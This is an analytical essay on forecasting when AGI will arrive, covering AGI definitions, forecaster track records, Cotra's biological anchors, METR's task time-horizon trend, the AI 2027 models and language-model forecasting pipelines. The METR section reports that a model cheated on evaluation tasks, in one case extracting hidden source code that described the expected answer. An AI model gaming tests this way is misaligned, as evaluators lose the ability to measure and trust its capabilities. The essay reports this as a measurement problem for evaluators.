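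The panel's agreement is also only a substitute for AGI's arrival. The panel might recognise AGI years after it arrives, or agree too early because an impressive product has just come out. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a similar confusion, in which an early result presented a forecast of what panelists would say as a forecast of what would happen. The Institute has since corrected it. A footnote in the 2026 post defines AGI differently, requiring a system to beat the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but covering the vast majority of tasks is easier than covering nearly all the tasks in every occupation, so the two definitions could easily give different dates.

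With a looser definition, some researchers can conclude that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained human. Twenty-two percent thought that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, and "a wide range" of tasks is a much easier standard to meet than every occupation.

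### Do good short-run forecasters know more about the long run?

Nobody can yet score any of these dates. Forecasters' records on short-run questions might help readers choose among them, if people who are right about the next three years are also more likely to be right about the next thirty.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters on 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to what happened.

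| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were more accurate here, but not overall. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Experts in each field expected more progress in their own technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate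 on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The Institute then found that the more accurate forecasters had no distinctive view of the risks up to 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the various long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. The accurate forecasters disagree with one another as much as everyone else does, so picking the best short-run forecasters would not resolve the disagreement. Short-run skill could still be useful in the long run, since nobody knows which long-run estimates are right.

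The test could also have missed a real relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. A score on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, is a noisy measure of skill. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and should make the measure less noisy.

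Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI performance on benchmarks. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a LessWrong post, reports that by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3 model had already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

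Such misses are a reason to move long-run forecasts earlier, but the size of the shift depends on the correlation between the benchmarks and the target. The middle half of the experts' conditional forecast for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 years. If a benchmark's date and AGI's date correlate at 0.3, a benchmark reached one standard deviation early should move the AGI forecast earlier by 0.3 × 19, or about 6 years. At a correlation of 0.8, the shift would be about 15 years. Several misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because AI benchmarks tend to rise together.

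### The case for and against measurable definitions

The forecasts for MATH, MMLU and hydrogen could be scored because the Institute asked about things it could measure. Nobody could have scored a forecast that AI would become "much better at reasoning" by 2025. Precise criteria also ensure that people who give different dates for AGI disagree about when it will arrive, not about what the term means, and that a change in the median from one year to the next reflects a change in forecasters' views.

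The drawback is gap error, because tests that once seemed to require general intelligence can turn out not to. By Mollick's tally, GPT-3 passed the Winograd test, but it was far from able to do most people's jobs. In Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the AI that settles the harder Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI, though there were only seven traders and they were betting play money. The opposite can also happen, if AGI arrives and nobody gives it the required tests.

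Having a person judge whether AGI exists avoids relying on outdated tests, but it makes the date depend on that person's opinion. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question will resolve clearly, but a forecaster has to predict both the state of AI and what Bostrom will think of it.

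A forecaster can keep the measurable question and separately estimate the chance that meeting its criteria would mean real AGI. The Metaculus median implies a 50% chance that its harder question resolves by October 2032. If the seven traders are right to put the chance that this would be real AGI at 24%, the combined chance is 12%. The forecaster would then add the chance that AGI arrives by that date without passing the tests. The 24% is a guess, but treating October 2032 as the date of AGI assumes the figure is 100%.

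## Compute and task length as substitutes in AI timeline models

A test that an AI system either passes or fails gives a forecaster little to extrapolate. Two other stand-ins grow steadily enough to plot. One is *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other is the length of the tasks that a system can complete. To turn either into a date, a forecaster needs its current level, its growth rate and the threshold at which she expects the target to arrive. She can measure the first two, but the threshold is a linking assumption, which she cannot settle by measuring today's systems more carefully.

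### The biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train *transformative AI*. Cold Takes' summary for laypeople, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different. Epoch AI points out that the method uses compute as a proxy for when such AI will arrive.

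Cotra began with the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew this number, so she took six reference points from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much compute as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from examples that each last seconds or minutes | 20% |
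| Medium horizon | The same, with examples that last from minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples that last from weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much compute as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Training compute rises in proportion to the length of an example.

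Cotra then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce this requirement, how quickly compute would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on one training run. Multiplying the yearly growth in these three gives the growth in *effective compute*, which counts a doubling of efficiency as equal to a doubling of hardware. If R is the compute required with 2020 algorithms, A the compute available in 2020 and g the yearly growth factor, then

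years until arrival = log(R/A) / log(g)

OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, transformative AI arrives after 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, in 2042. Cotra's median was later because she averaged over all the anchors and expected spending eventually to grow more slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

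### A growth rate that was too low

People can already check the forecast's growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Crox graded a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development to Cotra's framework and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson both assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The last column below applies these rates to the twelve orders of magnitude in the example.

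| Yearly growth | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten excess years. Cotra had said that she had thought about this component least. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She suspected that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than they would on transformative AI, so she assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would halve only about every two and a half years.

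That adjustment went the wrong way, but it explains less than half of the error. If Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, efficiency would have grown 1.7-fold a year, and the example would take about 18 years. The rest of the error came from the stand-in. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find. A decomposition can therefore have a gap error in one of its subquestions, even when the equation combining them is sound.

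The choice of anchor mattered less than many critics expected. Making the requirement a thousand times larger delays arrival by only 5.4 years at the assumed growth rate and 2.9 years at the observed rate. The highest and lowest anchors also roughly cancelled out. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The choice can still matter, because switching from examples that last a second to examples that last a year, about 30 million times as long, would add 13 years at the assumed growth rate.

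When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. That date agrees with many current forecasts, but nobody knows the true threshold yet, so there is much stronger evidence for the error in the growth rate than for the error in the date.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a related criticism. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the example, a forecaster who considered 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth equally likely would have had to take both 2042 and 2032 seriously.

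Cotra revised her dates after two years, but mostly for other reasons. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. One reason was that she changed her target from a system that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially in science, to one that could automate most AI research. She thought this would be enough because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This also changed the linking assumption, since she thought AI research might need only training on short examples, which takes less compute.

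She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten, a gap that 3.6-fold annual growth closes in less than two years. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that none of her revisions simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the most important parameter to change.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) objects to the approach rather than to any one number. He argues that the compute a brain uses is almost irrelevant to the compute an AI will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we can see that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their compute seems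 reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

Yudkowsky had seen such forecasts fail before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and expected strong AI by 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but strong AI had not been built by 2010. Yudkowsky compares the forecast to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The date depends on how much hardware AGI needs at each level of human knowledge and how quickly that knowledge grows, and Moravec's graph includes neither.

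He also argues that the error predictably makes the forecast date too late. Researchers rarely forget how to do things, so the hardware required falls as they learn more, and an estimate that assumes today's methods should be too high. Cotra's report included a term for algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky expected new methods to change the requirement in ways that a smooth trend would miss.

So far the record supports parts of both positions. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But her largest error was in the term for growing knowledge, and it made her date too late, as Yudkowsky had predicted. He had also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people invented something better while waiting, and his argument does not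 depend on which of these happens.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defends a more modest use of the anchors in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Somebody with enough compute to rerun evolution might need very little insight into how minds work, so the evolution anchor gives a rough upper limit on the compute needed for AGI. Yudkowsky's point about growing knowledge fits this use, since he also expects the true requirement to be lower. His point is a good reason to distrust 2052 as a best guess, but not to think that AGI must be much further away.

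### How METR measures task length

Cotra's forecast includes little about what AI systems should be able to do in the years before the threshold. A *time horizon* measures those abilities directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as the time skilled humans need for tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and the system usually finishes them much faster.

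The researchers at METR assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For a system with time horizon h, the fitted probability of completing a task of length t is

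p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50% whatever β is. In the 2025 data, horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.86. A system with a two-hour horizon would then do as follows.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
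| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 20 hours | 12% |

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

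Kwa and colleagues plotted each system's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average. They trust this rate more than any single system's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the horizons together and leaves the rate about the same.

The slope still depends on the tasks and the period. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the systems. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

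| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures match partly because METR reused the oldest systems' earlier horizons instead of retesting them. For the years since 2024, changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by almost a fifth.

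### From 16 hours to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, 167 hours, as their threshold. They cite an argument that an AI able to do a month's work could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful. The researchers do not claim that such an AI would be an AGI, since they tested only software and research tasks.

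If h is the present horizon in hours and D is the doubling time, the wait to reach 167 hours is log₂(167/h) × D. METR considers its current tasks able to measure horizons reliably only up to 16 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes log₂(10.4), or about 3.4 doublings. METR's most recent result at 80% success, published in May 2026, was 3.1 hours, and going from there to 167 hours takes about 5.7 doublings. A doubling time of four months is close to the 131-day doubling time since 2023.

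| Starting point | 89-day doublings | Four-month doublings | 207-day doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 10 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 17 months | 23 months | 39 months |

Counting from May 2026, the dates run from March 2027 to August 2029. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029 at 50% success. The long-run trend now puts that date more than a year earlier. They gave a range of about two years around their estimate, but said most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether results on these tasks would carry over to real work, neither of which the range accounted for.

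After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a 170-day doubling time to project that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% success in four years, in August 2029. Starting from a task length of 3.1 hours in May 2026 with the same doubling time gives January 2029. Shortening the doubling time to four months gives April 2028. The higher starting level and the faster growth therefore contributed about equally to the earlier date, though METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

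The success rate used to define the horizon also affects how fast it appears to grow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists the horizons in METR's data file. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months apart, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12.0 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The 80% horizon matters more to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of growth at four months per doubling.

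### When the measurement runs out

Above 16 hours, METR has too few tasks that the best systems fail. The new suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People have completed five of them under test conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

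| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | Further wait for 167 hours, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 16 months |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 5 months |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None |

METR's standard method counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, but this gives no credit for tasks that the model might have solved honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data on several long tasks, and the confidence interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. For this frontier model, METR therefore used the trend to help interpret a measurement that a forecaster would want to use to test the trend.

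### From long tasks to automated research

Even a precise time horizon would leave a gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or project. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge using some of their own code changes. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make the changes as the code's maintainers. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

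So if a system has a horizon of 16 hours for a contractor, its horizon for an experienced employee may be only one to three hours. Reaching 16 hours for the employee would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months. This experiment used a small number of code changes, so the factor could be quite different elsewhere.

Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources, but they improved on these about as fast as on cleaner ones. If that continues, messiness delays the date by a fixed number of doublings without slowing the trend. The delay may be long, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon 100 times shorter in some field would take 6.6 doublings to catch up, which is more than two years at four months per doubling.

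How easily someone can check the result seems to matter a great deal. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) limits its claim to software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check. On such tasks, agents can keep trying until an automatic test passes. Some research tasks are similar, such as making a program run faster, but choosing a promising question has no such test.

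Data on ordinary programming suggest that the gap is real. According to MIT Sloan's summary in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A forecaster who used the amount of code to estimate the gain in useful software would have greatly overestimated it. The 180% figure is the top of a range, which exaggerates the contrast, and open-ended AI research may respond differently from commercial software. But the most likely explanation is that somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and find people who want it, which is also true of research.

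### The two methods in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company in 2027 and far more capable systems soon follow. The forecasters used two methods to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of the company's best programmers faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

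The first, *time-horizon extension*, works like the calculation above. The forecaster chooses the task length a superhuman coder must handle, extends METR's trend to that length, and then allows for AI speeding up research along the way. The second, *benchmarks and gaps*, starts with the forecast date for AI reaching a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. The forecaster then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as handling larger code bases, working without quick feedback and bringing down costs.

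Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI reaches the score in mid-2026 and the remaining gaps would take 12, 6, 6 and 4 months at the present pace of research. The superhuman coder then arrives 28 months later, in late 2028. If AI doubles the pace of research, the gaps take 14 months and the date moves to late summer 2027. An advantage of this method is that it explicitly includes the gap error in the forecast. But the benchmark provides no data on how long each gap will take, so those times are judgements.

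The blogger titotal criticised both methods in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025). One of his main targets was an option in the first method that made each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. However many doublings the target requires, the wait can never exceed 10D. With a first doubling of five months, the waits are:

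| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| No limit | Never | 50 months |

If today's horizon turned out to be a thousand times shorter than a forecaster had thought, reaching her target would take ten more doublings. This would delay her date by more than four years if every doubling took the same time, but on the accelerating curve it would delay a target that had been ten doublings away by only 11 months. Titotal objected that such a curve largely determines the forecast regardless of the data on current systems, and that the forecasters had given too little evidence for it.

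Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that there is a conceptual reason to expect acceleration. An AI that could do everything people do would complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, whereas a horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite. Kwa and colleagues also note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. Lifland accepted some of the more technical criticisms and corrected the model. By July 2025 his median for AGI was 2033, partly because of these corrections.

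The conceptual argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards if AGI is possible, but not that it bends before the superhuman coder arrives or by 10% per doubling. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The faster growth since 2024 is some evidence for Lifland's view, but it could also be a single change of pace, which Astral Codex Ten connects with the invention of models that use more compute to think before they answer. These two explanations are hard to tell apart with a few years of data on a small number of systems.

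*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the AI 2027 scenario with the events of 2025 and derives a slower schedule. In this schedule, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### New data and changed assumptions in 2026

The AI Futures Project later replaced both methods with a single model that combines compute with task length. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In outline, the forecaster observes how the horizon has grown with effective compute, chooses the horizon the milestone needs, and calculates how much effective compute would produce it. The model then forecasts when that much will be available. Its threshold is based on the performance of existing systems, a more relevant comparison than the brain, which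 Cotra used. However, someone still has to choose the required horizon.

Reporters often treated changes in these dates as news about AI. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in such articles. To reduce the confusion, the model's website now defaults to Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's. The default matters because their forecasts differ by about two years.

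AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported Kokotajlo's shift to mid-2028 for the Automated Coder. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to METR's new set of tasks, and Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one.

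A simple extrapolation shows the effect these two changes can have without any new AI system. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, counts a year of work as 2,004 hours, and uses the doubling time since 2024.

| Tasks | Required horizon | Doublings | Wait from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Three years | 10.3 | 37 months |
| New | Three years | 10.1 | 30 months |
| New | One year | 8.6 | 25 months |

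Changing the tasks brings the date forward by seven months, and shortening the required horizon brings it forward by another five. The AI Futures model is more complicated, so these figures are not the actual contributions to Kokotajlo's revision of about 18 months. But they suggest that a large part of it could have come from measuring with different tasks and assuming a shorter required horizon. The new tasks are evidence about how capable existing systems already were, while the shorter horizon is a changed opinion about what those capabilities will make possible.

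There are reasonable arguments for a shorter requirement. Astral Codex Ten points out that most projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do, and that a company can do valuable work even if its average employee stays for less than a year. It also reports that the AI Futures team once guessed that AI would begin serious self-improvement at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though the matching figure on METR's graph might be totally different. A three-year requirement is 36 times as long as a one-month requirement, a difference of 5.2 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the choice between them shifts the forecast by 21 months, and no measurement of current systems would settle which is right.

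Lifland used the model's dates as one input to his forecast and adjusted them in both directions. In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

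The table separates the main reasons for each revision.

| When | Revision | New data | Changed model or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI median moves to 2033 | Evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down | Corrections to the *AI 2027* model |
| November 2025 | It moves to 2035 | | First results from the new model |
| Early 2026 | Both Automated Coder medians move about 18 months earlier | Horizons from METR's new tasks | Kokotajlo's required horizon falls from three years to one |
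| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier | More evidence | Improved model |
| Autumn 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | |

The August revision hardly changed the dates, but the forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident in them. The autumn revision was much larger and came mainly from a different kind of evidence. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is closer to the target than the length of a self-contained programming task is. A forecaster who uses that estimate no longer has to guess what horizon would speed up research, though she still has to judge how a twofold speed-up leads to research without people.

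## Decomposition done by language models

Language models can split a question, research the parts and combine the answers in minutes, so researchers can compare forecasts made with and without subquestions on hundreds of events.

A 2024 forecasting system by Danny Halawi and colleagues already had a language model break questions into subquestions, which guided its searches for news. Newer systems also forecast the subquestions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe such a pipeline from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. An agent here is a language model that can search the web and read what it finds. The pipeline has four steps:

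1. An agent researches the target question and summarises what it finds.
2. Another agent writes three to five subquestions, each with background and exact criteria for a yes.
3. Agents research and forecast each subquestion without knowing the target.
4. A model reads all the research and all the forecasts, then gives a probability for the target.

One target was whether a British bill on criminal sentencing, introduced in September 2025, would become law by the end of the year. A chain of conditions would multiply the chances that the bill passes each remaining stage in time. The pipeline might include questions about the same stages, but in its last step the model makes the final forecast without a formula. It is instructed to use the earlier forecasts if they help and not to anchor on them too much. A subquestion that turns out not to be necessary for the target therefore doesn't automatically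 distort the forecast, as it would in a chain. But nobody can see how much each answer changed the final forecast.

### A trial on 500 questions

Bosse and colleagues tested the pipeline on 500 questions about politics, markets, court cases, wars and the weather, all with outcomes due by the end of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the research and forecast the subquestions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecasts, once with the subquestions and once without.

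| Measure | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.122 to 0.161 | 0.115 to 0.149 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The two intervals overlap a lot, but their width mostly reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. Because both sets of forecasts cover the same questions, the researchers could compare them directly. They drew 500 questions at random from the sample 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw, and the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the draws. The researchers call the improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold even in a one-sided test, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

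### Calibration and refinement

A forecaster can improve her Brier score through *calibration* and *refinement*. She is calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events she rates at 70% occur. Refinement means giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Someone who gives every event the base rate has perfect calibration but no refinement.

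To measure both, Bosse and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins by probability. Let wₖ be the share of all forecasts that fall in bin k, fₖ the average forecast in that bin, oₖ the share of its events that happened, and ō the share of all events that happened. Then

calibration error = sum of wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

refinement = sum of wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

Brier score ≈ calibration error − refinement + ō(1 − ō)

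The last term depends only on the questions, and was about 0.207 in this trial.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% probability to half of her questions and 10% to the other half. Events in the first group happen 48% of the time and events in the second 10%, or 29% overall. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.007, her refinement is 0.19² = 0.036, and her Brier score is 0.177. If she said 48% instead of 60%, her score would improve to 0.170, although she would know nothing more about any particular question.

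In the trial, the subquestions reduced the calibration error by 0.018, which means the final forecasts matched the observed frequencies better. They also reduced refinement by 0.008, which means the forecasts were slightly worse at separating events that would happen from those that would not. The loss of refinement may be due to chance, since the researchers give no interval for it. But one would expect new information to help the model distinguish between cases, and there is no sign that the extra research did so.

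Better calibration is a real improvement, but simpler methods can also achieve it. Replacing each original forecast with the actual frequency in its bin would have given a Brier score of about 0.116, well below the 0.132 with subquestions. That correction uses hindsight, so it is only a limit on what recalibration could achieve. A cruder correction was available beforehand. In the full set of 1,499 questions from which the sample was drawn, 29% of the events happened, while the average forecasts of the five model combinations ranged from 37% to 42%. If Gemini 3 Pro's average was at the bottom of that range, subtracting eight percentage points from every forecast would have improved its score by roughly 0.006, two thirds of the gain from subquestions. A forecaster could have guessed the direction of this correction, because only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes.

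Gemini 3 Pro's calibration also had more room to improve in the sample than in the full set of questions. Without subquestions, its calibration error over all 1,499 questions was 0.013, half its error in the sample.

### More research or better structure

As in the experiments on people, decomposition is confounded with effort here, because the forecasts with subquestions drew on more research. The extra research also came later, since the agents researched the targets on 21 October and the subquestions on 23 October, with some repeats on 27 October. Two days is short compared with the ten weeks until the end of the year, but it could have mattered for the questions about fast-moving events such as the war in Gaza.

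These confounds matter less because the trial was meant to check that more effort produces better answers to the questions. To measure the effect of decomposition alone, researchers would have to give both methods the same information.

The simplest experiments test prompts, giving the model only the question and an instruction. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions about December 2024. The table shows the instructions closest to decomposition and two others. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from several factors, like the one for Polaroid film.

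| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

Only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was statistically significant. The standard errors were about 0.005, so a gain as large as the one in the FutureSearch trial is still possible for time decomposition but unlikely for the other two. The argument about coherent beliefs predicts this null result, because a model that can't look anything up can only recombine its existing beliefs.

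Decomposition may even do harm, possibly because all three kinds made the models' answers more extreme, as the last column shows. By contrast, conditioned assessment seems to have helped Kleinmuntz's business students partly by making their answers less extreme.

In a second study with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a longer prompt that experienced human forecasters had written for earlier research. It tells the model to give odds for the target, list two or three related statements, give new odds for the target assuming that each is true, and then give an overall answer. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, a significant effect in the main analysis but not in a simpler one after correcting for the number of tests.

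The prompt leaves out two questions used in conditioned assessment, how likely the related statements are and how likely the target is if they are false. A model that considers only two or three events that would make the target more likely can easily give too high a forecast. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while the models' averages over all the prompts in the study were between about 42% and 45%. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it by adding the missing questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle such instructions better.

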